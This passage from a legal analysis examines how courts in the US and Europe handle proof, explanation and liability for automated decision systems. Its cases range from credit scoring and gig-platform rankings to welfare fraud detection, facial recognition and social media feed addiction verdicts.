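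Nobody needed a regression to find the cause in that case, since changing a single entry changed the result. The lender's defence was that the statistics were accurate, and the tribunal held that they did not excuse judging a man by his group instead of his own finances. The U.S. Supreme Court took a similar view in *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), when it refused to let an employer charge women more for their pensions although women on average live longer. (The later *SCHUFA* case, also about a credit score, concerned EU rules on automated decisions, not discrimination.)

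A variable can also describe an applicant's group without naming it. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest, whose model had used the average loan default rate at each applicant's college. The state alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often. An applicant's college is not a protected trait, so the Finnish reasoning would not apply directly, but there is a similar objection that a borrower with a good record gets a worse score because of how other people repaid.

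### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Retraining a model without a suspect variable can provide evidence about both cause and justification. Suppose a lender's model approves 60 percent of white applicants and 42 percent of Black applicants. An expert removes recent inquiries, retrains the model, and gets 59 and 47 percent. The gap falls from 18 points to 12, which suggests that the variable caused about a third of the original gap. Donato found that this kind of evidence was missing.

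The estimate can be misleading when two variables carry nearly the same information. Removing either one may change nothing, because the retrained model gives more weight to the other, so the expert has to remove them together as well as separately.

The same experiment matters at the third step, where the claimant proposes an alternative. Suppose the share of approved borrowers who default rises from 3.0 to 3.1 percent under the new model, which adds $1 million in defaults on $1 billion of equally sized loans. The test in the federal housing regulation is whether another practice could serve the lender's interests with a less discriminatory effect, and a court might well accept such a small cost. The Ninth Circuit requires an alternative that is "equally effective", and the lender would win on a literal reading of that phrase.

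Lenders also object that an expert who tries thousands of models will find some that look both fair and accurate by luck. The parties should therefore test the chosen model on data that was not used to choose it. A second objection is that choosing a model for its racial results is itself disparate treatment. Lenders can cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a city that threw out a promotion exam because of the racial pattern in its results. The analogy is weaker when a lender compares models before scoring anyone, because no applicant loses a result they have already earned.

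Lenders also have an incentive not to search for alternatives, because finding one and rejecting it creates a document that claimants can obtain in discovery. If a lender never searches, claimants must pay an expert to do the work.

### The rules in December 2026

Federal agencies have withdrawn much of their support for disparate impact claims, most sharply in lending. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, published a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow such claims. The rule took effect on 21 July. The law firm Husch Blackwell notes in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) that the agency had never taken this position and that most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed it. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, criticized the rule in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity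 Act Protections* (2026).

Courts may not agree with the CFPB, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig points out in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). Since 2024, federal judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The Ninth Circuit allowed disparate impact claims under the lending law in 1982, and in 2025 Wells Fargo did not dispute that they were available, but lenders now have a reason to do so.

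Disparate impact claims have firmer support in housing because the Supreme Court itself recognised them there. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) cannot undo that, but on 14 January 2026 it proposed to remove its disparate impact regulations and leave the question to the courts. Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Remove Its Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Rule* (2026) reports that HUD had already told an appeals court it intended to reconsider the latest version, from 2023, which an industry lawsuit was challenging. HUD (2026) justified the proposal by arguing that its rules presumed unlawful discrimination whenever outcomes differed between groups. This is a poor description of the regulation, which requires the claimant to prove what caused the difference. Five weeks after the proposal, the Second Circuit applied the regulation to Carmen Arroyo's claim, and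 she lost because she had not met that burden.

Fourteen state attorneys general have moved the other way, issuing guidance on 17 September 2026 that federal and state protections in housing, lending and other fields remain enforceable, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), an advocacy group. The group's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* calls 2025 the year of "institutional adoption and deregulation" of AI in housing.

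A renter or mortgage applicant can therefore bring a disparate impact claim under the Fair Housing Act with or without HUD's regulation. Someone refused a car loan or a credit card has no claim under that Act, and would have to persuade a judge that the CFPB has misread the lending law or find a state law that covers the refusal.

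## European rules that make the operator explain a decision

An American who sues a lender for turning her down usually has to find the cause in a system she cannot see, and she loses if she fails. Claimants in continental Europe may get even fewer documents from the other side, but two parts of EU law help them. In discrimination cases, the burden of proof moves to the defendant once the claimant has shown facts that suggest discrimination. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people can also ask how a program reached certain decisions about them without suing first.

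### Pay that nobody could explain

In the 1980s the Danish manufacturer Danfoss added individual supplements to its basic wages, partly for mobility, training and length of service. According to Úřad vlády ČR's *Handels- og Kontorfunktionaerernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening for Danfoss*, a Czech government summary of the case, a woman could not find out why a man doing the same work earned more. A union brought a case for two women, with figures for 157 workers showing that men earned 6.85 percent more on average. It argued that nobody could expect it to prove more.

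In its 1989 Danfoss judgment, the EU Court of Justice ruled that if a pay system is "totally lacking in transparency" and a woman shows that women earn less on average than men across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. An employee who cannot see how her employer sets pay can only compare averages, so requiring more proof from her would leave her without effective protection. The Court did not decide whether Danfoss had discriminated, because when a national court refers a question, the EU judges interpret the law and the national court applies it to the facts.

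The Court also told the arbitration board how an employer could defend each pay supplement. It could reward training, or a willingness to work at different times and places, if that mattered for the employee's particular tasks. It could reward length of service without special justification, because experience usually makes people better at their jobs. In 2006 the Court added that an employer must justify rewarding length of service if an employee raises serious doubts about whether experience improves performance in her job. A hospital that marks down career breaks could try a similar defence, though a two-year gap is not the same as a lack of experience.

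The *Danfoss* rule helps only a claimant who has figures, and Galina Meister had none. Meister, an engineer born in Russia in 1961, applied twice for a software job at the German company Speech Design. It rejected her both times without an interview or a reason. She sued for discrimination and asked for the file of whoever got the job. In *Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012), the Court of Justice held that EU law gave her no right to this information. It also held that a German judge could count the company's refusal to disclose anything, and its failure to interview someone whose expertise matched the advertisement, among the facts that raise a presumption of discrimination.

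In a 2012 Dutch commentary, *Het kip-ei-probleem van prima facie bewijs bij discriminatie* ("The chicken-and-egg problem of prima facie evidence in discrimination"), Veldman doubted that this gave national judges enough to go on. The doubt proved justified in 2013, when Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled against Meister. A company's silence can strengthen other evidence, but it is unlikely to be enough for someone who has only a rejection letter.

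### When a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives banks a score that predicts whether a person will repay a loan. After a bank refused a loan to a woman known as OQ, she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms. It kept the factors and their weights secret, and said its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

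Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Companies may make them only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly agrees. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency makes such a decision when it produces a score, if the bank "draws strongly" on that score. Otherwise, the agency could refuse to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

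That ruling depended on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, makes the same point. Another agency could therefore avoid Article 22 if it shows that its clients often lend to people with low scores. Its clients' approval records would be better evidence of this than its contracts, because nearly every contract will state that the client makes the final decision.

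The Second Circuit cleared CoreLogic partly because the landlord had made the final decision, whereas the Court of Justice looked at how much the score mattered in practice. The comparison is loose because the American judges were asking who had caused a discriminatory rejection.

The GDPR also puts the burden of proof on whoever controls the processing. That party must be able to show that the processing complies with the law's basic principles, such as accuracy and fairness. A person who complains about a score does not have to prove that the agency's method is unsound before the agency has to defend it.

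### How much explanation is enough

An Austrian phone company refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked for an explanation, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent suggested that her credit was very good. In 2019 an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR, either by not explaining the logic of the check or by not saying why it couldn't. The agency still sent nothing more, and the case returned to court over what the agency had to do to comply.

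An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the agency to hand over CK's data, the formula, the value it had given each factor, and other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the result. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held instead that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had "actually applied" to her data. A formula alone would not be enough, because few people could understand it. A description of every step would not be enough either. The agency could not use the complexity of its system as an excuse.

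The judges suggested that an agency could tell a customer how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. For instance, it might say that she would have got the contract if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. This is the "but for" test from American discrimination law, except that the company runs it and has to report the answer.

A company can choose which change to report, though. If CK would also have passed had she been ten years younger, an explanation that mentioned only her address would be accurate but would omit the more important fact. One customer's explanation also doesn't show how the system treats women or older people as a group. The customer could use it to start a discrimination claim, but she would need many more explanations to find a pattern.

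Dun & Bradstreet argued that the details, including its calculation logic and exact data sources, were trade secrets, according to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. An Austrian statute generally excluded the right of access if it would endanger such a secret. The Court ruled that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see.

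### The ranking of Deliveroo's riders

National courts have had to decide what happens when an operator gives no adequate explanation. In Bologna, three trade unions sued the food delivery company Deliveroo over its system for booking work. Every Monday the best-ranked riders could book sessions from 11 a.m., the next group from 3 p.m. and the rest from 5 p.m., by which time many sessions were gone. The ranking depended on how often riders worked at busy times and how reliable they were. Riders who did not log in within the first 15 minutes of a session they had booked lost points, whatever their reason.

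The unions said this punished riders who went on strike. Deliveroo answered that the booking system was optional, that riders could cancel without penalty until a session started, and that they were always free not to work. In November 2020 it stopped using the ranking for bookings and asked the judge to end the case. The Tribunale di Bologna refused because the unions also wanted damages and a declaration that the system had been discriminatory.

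On 31 December 2020 Judge Chiara Zompì ruled for the unions. Italian law forbids discrimination because of a person's beliefs, which the country's highest court had held to include trade union membership. Bringing the case under that law gave the unions an easier burden of proof (Purificato, *Behind the scenes of Deliveroo's algorithm*, 2021). They showed that the ranking treated someone on strike or ill the same as someone absent for a trivial reason, as quoted in Bollettino ADAPT's *Algoritmi e lavoro tramite piattaforma digitale* (2021). Deliveroo then had to answer, but it did not explain how it calculated the rankings. The system did make exceptions for some injuries and for technical faults on the platform, so the company could evidently consider the reason for an absence when it wanted to.

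The court awarded €50,000 in damages and ordered Deliveroo to publish the decision, according to IOE's *Bologna Labour Court held a previously used algorithm of a platform company*. Deliveroo objected that the trial had not identified a single rider who had suffered discrimination, All Global News reported. The unions did not compare the rankings of strikers and other riders, but they did not need to, because a rule that takes points from anyone who misses a booked session will obviously cost strikers points. A learned ranking would have been much harder to challenge on this basis, since the judge could not have read the rule.

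### Drivers dismissed by software

Drivers for Uber and Ola relied directly on the GDPR. Several Uber drivers had lost their accounts after the company's software flagged their trips as possible fraud. When they asked why, they got little more than standard messages. Uber replied that Article 22 did not apply because its staff had reviewed each case. A district court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its international headquarters, largely accepted this argument in 2021.

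On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding. It held that Uber had not shown that the review was more than symbolic. Uber had not explained what its reviewers knew or were qualified to judge, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts. The court required Uber to prove these points, since only Uber could know them, and ordered it to explain the decisions. Uber and Ola also had to tell drivers more about automated decisions on fares, ride allocation and, in Ola's case, the "fraud probability score" it gave each driver. Both companies had claimed that this would reveal trade secrets or help cheats, but the court found that they had not justified their refusal.

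The drivers won the right to an explanation, but the judges did not decide whether any driver had cheated. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had still not complied properly and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

If an employee's signature were enough to make a decision human, companies could avoid the GDPR's rules on automated decisions by having someone sign off on the software's output. Evidence of a real review could include how long reviewers spend on each case, how often they overrule the software, and what information they have besides its score. A court should ask for an explanation if a reviewer overrules only two flags in 10,000.

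### Public bodies that had not checked

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for welfare and tax fraud. It combined records that different public bodies held about people, such as their income, benefits, debts and housing, and flagged some of those people for investigation. Civil rights groups argued that it violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and that it reinforced prejudice because the government used it in poor neighbourhoods.

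On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI, the Dutch government's fraud-detection system, violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had described a fairly simple system, but the claimants believed it might learn from data. The judges could not tell who was right because the government had not disclosed the risk model or the indicators, or given them any other information they could check. They saw a danger that SyRI would discriminate against poorer people and immigrants, but they did not find that it had done so. The government lost because it could not show that the law contained enough safeguards to justify the intrusion on privacy.

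In a separate Dutch scandal, an inspection found that the tax administration's program for checking childcare benefit claims had included an indicator for whether the applicant was Dutch. The indicator was in use from March 2016 to October 2018, and each month staff reviewed the 100 claims with the highest risk scores. The data protection authority, which could identify the indicator because it was explicitly named in the program, fined the finance minister €2.75 million in 2021.

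South Wales Police used software from the Japanese company NEC to compare the faces of passers-by with a watch list. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said the cameras had scanned him while he was shopping in Cardiff and again at a protest. English law requires public authorities to give proper consideration to avoiding discrimination. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales found that the police had not done this, because they had never tried to find out whether the software made more mistakes with women or with people from ethnic minorities.

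The police had analysed the sex and ethnicity of the people the software matched. The judges saw that this could not reveal a bias, because the police had deleted the data on everyone else and so did not know who had walked past the cameras. If 20 of 100 false matches are Black people, for example, the software looks fair in a crowd that was 20 percent Black and badly biased in one that was 2 percent Black. An NEC employee testified that the company had trained the software on a balanced set of faces, but NEC would not release the details because they were commercially confidential. The court replied that the police could not meet their own legal duty by relying on a vendor's secret data.

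The court did not find that the software was biased, and Bridges did not have to prove that it was. He also won on two other points, including that the police had too much discretion over whom to put on the watch list and where to use the cameras. But the equality duty applies only to public bodies and those carrying out public functions in Britain, so a shop that bought the same software would not have to run these checks under it.

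People who want to undo a decision about themselves may get much less help. In *A Biased Fraud Detection Algorithm*, Zußner (2026) and scholars from several other countries considered a hypothetical case in which a program flags a foreigner for benefit fraud and he cannot prove that he was unemployed. The German contributors concluded that he would have to repay the money even if the program flagged foreigners more often. He must prove his entitlement, and German administrative law does not exclude evidence just because an unlawful search produced it. Zußner concluded that in Austria a welfare group had no right to the source code but could ask how many foreigners and citizens the program had flagged. Those two numbers would probably be more useful than the code for a discrimination claim.

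### The new law on defective products

In the GDPR cases, the courts considered whether a company had explained its decision. A person injured by software has to prove that it was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The EU's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, keeps that burden on the victim but makes it lighter. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable without being at fault.

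Suppose an insulin pump that learns its user's habits gives a patient a dangerous overdose. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as the pump's readings and her hospital records, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court may require the manufacturer to present this evidence in an understandable form, and must protect trade secrets. The manufacturer can also ask for evidence from her.

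The court must presume that the pump was defective in any of these situations:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence the court ordered
- the patient shows that the pump broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction caused the harm in normal use

If the claimant establishes a defect and the harm is of a kind that typically results from it, the court also presumes causation. If the case is too technical for her to prove even after disclosure, the court presumes a defect, causation, or both once she shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

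The last presumption will probably matter more in some countries than in others. A German judge normally has to be personally convinced of a fact, so accepting a likely defect is a real lowering of the standard. An Irish judge already asks whether a fact is more probable than not, and may see little difference between that and "likely".

The directive mostly targets vendors. An operator who only uses a product is not normally liable under the directive unless he has substantially modified the product. The directive also covers only certain kinds of harm to individuals, mainly death, injury, and damage to private property or data. The hospital's rejected applicant could not use it because it does not cover the loss of a job, and neither could CK or an Uber driver.

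EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. The directive applies only to products that reach the market after the deadline, so a pump sold in November 2026 remains under the old rules everywhere. If a country misses the deadline, a victim there cannot normally rely on the directive against a private company, but courts must still interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

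A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered operators as well. Under the text the European Commission proposed in September 2022, a court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence. If the defendant refused, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached its duty of care and, under certain conditions, that the breach had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. The withdrawal matters most to people who suffer financial harm through an operator's carelessness, because they must rely on national law and its rules on evidence. Rejected job applicants can still use the shifting burden of proof in discrimination cases if they can find enough facts to trigger it.

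### Trade secrets and blameless operators

Companies object that these rules force them to reveal valuable secrets. The procedure in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* is a reasonable answer, since a judge can read the formula without giving it to the customer. Antunes (2025), in *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring*, argues from the ruling that laws need revision if they automatically exempt secrets from disclosure. The procedure partly disadvantages the customer, who may have to argue about evidence that only the judge has seen. Judges will also need experts, as the Vienna court did, and a data protection authority with thousands of complaints cannot hire one for each.

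One person's explanation tells a competitor very little, but someone with thousands of them might be able to reconstruct much of a scoring model, particularly a simple one. A fraudster could also use precise thresholds to avoid a flag. These risks are a good reason to withhold exact weights from the public, but they did not justify the Dutch government's decision to give the judges nothing they could check.

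The harder objection is that a court may penalise an operator who did nothing wrong. An employer with an opaque pay system may have an average pay gap between men and women that arose by chance or from a fair criterion, and under *Danfoss* he loses if he cannot show this. Small companies are more at risk because they buy software from vendors who may refuse to explain it. But an employer, unlike a job applicant, can refuse to buy a program unless the vendor provides test results.

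An employer who tested the software and kept the results should not automatically lose under the discrimination rules just because he can't say why it rejected a particular person. He only has to prove that he did not discriminate. Results showing that men and women with similar qualifications had the same chance of an interview would be strong evidence of that, even if nobody could trace the calculation. The GDPR is stricter, since a company must explain a decision that falls under Article 22 however complex the model is. A lender whose model is too complicated to explain would have to simplify it or let an employee with real authority make the decision.

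## Content feeds, moderation and proof that they caused harm

A bank that uses a program to refuse a loan does not deny that the refusal was its own act, but social networks often deny that what their software shows users is theirs. When a platform's software shows a child a dangerous video, somebody else made the video, and American law usually lets the victim sue only that person. Someone who sues over a content feed, the stream of posts that software selects for each user, has to overcome this objection before a court will consider whether the feed caused her harm.

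### Whether a feed is the platform's own conduct

In 1995 a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a user's defamatory messages, partly because it screened and edited what people posted. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Section 230 is a defence, so the platform has to show that it applies.

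In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a law that covers anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to a terrorist act. They argued that the companies had hosted the group's posts and recommended them to users. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the complaint was insufficient, without relying on Section 230. As the family described them, the algorithms matched any post with any user likely to view it and gave Islamic State no special treatment. The companies knew in general that terrorists used their services, but the family did not allege that the gunman had used those services to plan the attack.

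In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), platforms did not want the courts to see their feeds as neutral. Florida and Texas had restricted their power to remove or demote posts, and trade groups argued that the laws violated the companies' freedom of speech. The justices returned both cases to the lower courts without deciding whether the laws were valid. The majority nevertheless wrote that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is "expressive activity", as Communications Daily's *Third Circuit Finds TikTok Could Be Liable for Algorithmic Feed* (2024) reports. The majority was discussing feeds in which a platform enforces its own rules about content, and it expressly left open whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to how users behave.

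The Third Circuit soon relied on that protection to rule against a platform. Nylah Anderson, who was ten, died after copying the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. Her mother alleged that TikTok knew about the challenge and that its algorithm had put a video of it on Nylah's For You Page, the app's main feed. According to the ABA Journal's *TikTok algorithm eliminates defense in suit alleging 'Blackout Challenge' led to death*, the appeals court reinstated the suit on 27 August 2024 after a trial judge had dismissed it under Section 230. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, Judge Patty Shwartz reasoned that if a feed is the platform's own speech under the First Amendment, it must also be the platform's own speech under Section 230, which covers only other people's speech. The court made no finding about what TikTok's software did, but it suggested that the result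 might have been different if Nylah had searched for the video herself.

Under *Anderson*, a platform that wins free speech protection for its feed loses its Section 230 immunity from lawsuits over that feed. The Federalist Society's *Let the Algorithm Speak?* describes the protection and the immunity as inversely related. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit* (2024), thought the ruling left little of the statute. McBrien (2024), in *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, agreed with the court that Section 230 did not cover claims about TikTok's own design, but argued that it had reached this result in the wrong way.

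The critics of the reasoning are right. A newspaper expresses a judgement when it chooses to print a reader's letter, but the reader still wrote the letter. Section 230 is about who provided the words or pictures, and the claim by Nylah's mother depended on what the video showed. In 1995 a court treated Prodigy as a publisher because it selected and edited posts, so a rule that removes protection from any platform that selects posts comes close to restoring the law that Congress meant to change.

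*M.P. v. Meta Platforms Inc* (2025) arose from Dylann Roof's murder of nine people at a historically Black church in Charleston in 2015. The daughter of one victim, the Reverend Clementa Pinckney, claimed that Facebook's algorithm was a defective product that had fed Roof racist posts because divisive material keeps people on the site. The Fourth Circuit majority reasoned that she could not show that the algorithm was dangerous without showing that it favoured one kind of content over another, and that sorting content is what publishers do. Newspaper editors, for example, put the stories they expect to sell above the fold.

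Judge Rushing, who dissented in part, drew a line that seems more workable than the Third Circuit's. She agreed that Section 230 covers the choice of posts in a feed, but argued that when Facebook recommends that a user join a group, the message is Facebook's own. The majority replied that the daughter had never alleged that Roof saw such a recommendation or joined a group because of one, but it did not reject Rushing's argument.

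The Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal on 6 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Rejects Bid to Sue Meta Over Church Shooting* (2025). So a claim about a recommended video may survive in Pennsylvania but fail in Virginia.

Evidence about how the feed works can help a platform on one issue and hurt it on another. If engineers testify that the software only predicts what each person will watch, that supports the defence used in *Taamneh*, but it also puts the feed among those whose free speech protection *Moody* left undecided. A platform that demotes posts it considers harmful has a stronger free speech claim. But the records of its rules would show that it could recognise such posts, and a claimant could use them to prove knowledge, much as prosecutors used the cancellation rules in Michael Coscia's trading software.

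### The first verdict on platform design

A 20-year-old Californian, known in court as K.G.M., avoided much of this dispute by suing over how the apps worked instead of what they showed her. She started using YouTube at about six and Instagram at nine. According to the Cobb County Courier, she said features such as likes, unpredictable rewards, infinite scroll and autoplay made her addicted, and that the addiction fuelled depression, anxiety, a distorted view of her body and suicidal thoughts. She sued for negligence (a failure to take reasonable care) and failure to warn. TikTok and Snapchat settled before the trial, leaving Meta and Google as the defendants.

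Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court (2025) refused all four companies summary judgment on 5 November 2025. Meta argued that infinite scroll had merely led K.G.M. to posts by other people. Kuhl answered that a feature can itself cause harm, even if it does so by impelling someone to keep looking at harmful posts. She distinguished *Moody*, reasoning that an endless feed affects users whatever it contains and so is unlike an editor's choice of articles.

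K.G.M. got to trial on modest evidence. She testified that infinite scroll had harmed her and that autoplay had contributed to her addiction. An expert witness, Dr Bagot, gave the opinion that such features can cause the kinds of harm K.G.M. suffered. Neither is strong proof that the features harmed her. A user cannot observe how long she would have watched without autoplay, and an expert opinion that a feature can cause anxiety does not show that it did so in a particular person. Kuhl left the question of whether the features had harmed K.G.M. to the jury. She also left to the jury TikTok's argument that K.G.M. was already unwell before she joined, because later use might have made her worse.

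In response to the failure-to-warn claim, the companies said K.G.M. had never read their terms of service. Her expert replied that a warning should be large and prominent. Her mother testified that she had learned of the dangers from a television programme and would never have given her daughter a phone had she known earlier.

The jury instructions quoted in *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling* (Calvert, 2026) did not allow jurors to hold a company liable for allowing other people's content on its platform or for recommending it. Jurors could consider only harm from the platform's design or operation. This is nearly the opposite of *Anderson*, where TikTok could be held liable only because of its recommendation.

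The jury returned its verdict on 25 March 2026. On the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026), the jurors found that Meta had been negligent in designing or operating Instagram and that this was "a substantial factor" in causing harm to K.G.M. They also found that Meta knew, or should have known, that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors, and that it had failed to warn them adequately. They reached the same conclusions about YouTube. MLex reported that ten of the twelve jurors agreed, which is enough in a California civil case. The jury awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70 percent of each and YouTube 30 percent.

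The causation test helped K.G.M. considerably. California's standard jury instruction defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. PBS's *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial* reported that Meta pointed to her turbulent home life and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. That defense would have been powerful if she had needed to prove that social media was the main cause of her illness, but under the test the jury used, a difficult childhood and a badly designed app could both have contributed.

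To make the punitive award, the jurors had to find by clear and convincing evidence that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. In California a company is liable for punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in the conduct or approved it, so K.G.M. needed evidence of what people inside the companies knew. Her lawyers used company documents and witnesses to show this, according to Product Law Perspective (2026). These documents were probably the most important difference between her case and that of the Charleston victim's daughter, whose complaint failed before she could demand any. The documents could not show by themselves that a feature had harmed K.G.M., because a manager may know that a design is risky for teenagers in general even if it did not affect a particular one.

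Unlike someone who claims disparate impact, K.G.M. did not have to identify which practice harmed her. Her jury had to consider only the "design or operation" of each app, so nobody knows whether it blamed infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications or some combination. Meta and Google had asked Kuhl to rule on each feature separately, but California procedure allows such a ruling only if it disposes of an entire claim.

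After the trial, Meta argued that K.G.M. had been addicted to other people's content, not to the platform (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). On 9 June 2026 Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed K.G.M. regardless of any content on it (Insurance Journal, 2026). A Californian judge who considers ordering a new trial may weigh the evidence herself, so this ruling carries more weight than her decision to let the case reach a jury. Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and Google said it planned to appeal too.

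Calvert collected several objections to the verdict. The constitutional scholar Erwin Chemerinsky noted that television series and novels also use cliffhangers to hold their audience. This is a good reason to be careful about calling every absorbing design negligent, though novels end and K.G.M. was a child when the features first affected her. The *Wall Street Journal*'s editors raised the harder problem that K.G.M. had been exposed to domestic abuse when she was young, and that most children who use social media do not experience severe problems.

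Her trial was the first in a series meant to guide thousands of similar lawsuits, but no other injured user has obtained a verdict that would show whether hers was typical. *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a Florida teenager dropped his case days before the next trial, after every defendant except Meta had settled. *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that Meta settled with two more teenagers in October, one of them after jury selection had begun, which left Snap as the only defendant.

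### A claim that does not need an injured user

New Mexico won a much larger sum from Meta without having to prove what caused any one child's illness. The state accused Meta of misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and of endangering children. It used internal messages, other documents and testimony from child safety experts to show that Meta had repeatedly ignored warnings. On 24 March 2026, the day before the K.G.M. verdict, a jury found Meta liable after less than a day of deliberation and ordered it to pay $375 million, or $5,000 per violation (Crowell & Moring, *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era*, 2026).

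In a case about misleading consumers, the main evidence is a comparison between what a company told the public and what its staff told each other, so the court does not have to separate the effect of a feed from the effect of a violent home. The verdict establishes very little about whether feeds cause harm, because Meta could have made the same misleading statements about a platform that turned out to be harmless.

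Other states sued under similar laws. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey were the first of 29 states to go to trial against Meta in a federal court in Oakland in August 2026. Bansal (2026), in *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*, explains that the jury was only advisory and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers would make the final decision. Meta settled before she ruled, and she approved a $17.1 billion deal with the 29 states, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Settlements that Meta reached that month with nearly every state and territory are worth up to $18 billion and include changes to how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers.

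### Reasons for a hidden account

People also complain about posts that a platform hides. In the United States, *Moody* makes such claims difficult because removing or demoting a post under the platform's own rules is usually protected speech. In the EU, the Digital Services Act (DSA) lets platforms moderate, but Article 17 requires a platform that removes or demotes a user's post to tell the user the facts it relied on, the legal or contractual ground, whether it used automated tools, and how to challenge the decision.

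Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic and privacy activist, was a paying subscriber to X. In October 2023 he posted criticism of the European Commission, and X stopped suggesting his account to people who searched for it without telling him, a practice known as shadow banning. He sued without a lawyer under the European small claims procedure. In November X told him that automated moderation meant to detect posts associated with child sexual exploitation had restricted his account. X did not identify the post until January 2024, when it also said that it had lifted the restriction after a review.

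On 5 July 2024 the Court of Amsterdam (2024) ruled for the claimant. It found that X had broken Article 17 of the DSA by not giving reasons, and Article 12 by not offering users a proper point of contact (Golunova, 2024, *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*). *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024) describes this as the first ruling on shadow banning under Article 17 and the first award of damages under the DSA.

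Mekić needed to show that X had restricted his account without properly telling him, and X's messages confirmed most of that. He did not have to prove why X's software had flagged him or that anyone at X disliked his opinions. In a parallel case under the GDPR, the court ordered X to explain the factors behind the automated decision, including users' "reputation scores" and an internal record called Guano that tracks moderation actions on an account. X faced a penalty of €4,000 for each day it failed to comply, Pinsent Masons reported.

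Techdirt, a technology news site, objected that a duty to give reasons forces platforms to explain themselves to trolls and would effectively ban secretly hiding malicious users. The concern is reasonable, and Article 17 addresses only part of it, by exempting deceptive commercial spam sent in bulk. But Mekić was not a troll. A filter meant to catch child abuse had flagged his political argument, and he could not contest the mistake without knowing about it. A statement of reasons does not have to reveal enough to let a spammer evade the filter.

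In a later Dutch case, the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram did not preserve a user's choice of a chronological feed. On 2 October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to keep that setting when a Dutch user reopens the app or moves to another part of it, according to Golunova's *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right* (2025). The ruling came in summary proceedings, a fast Dutch procedure for provisional orders, and Bits of Freedom did not have to prove that the personalised feed had harmed anyone. Agence Europe's *Dutch courts require Meta to offer a news feed* reported that Meta announced an appeal and said the matter belonged to the European Commission rather than national courts.

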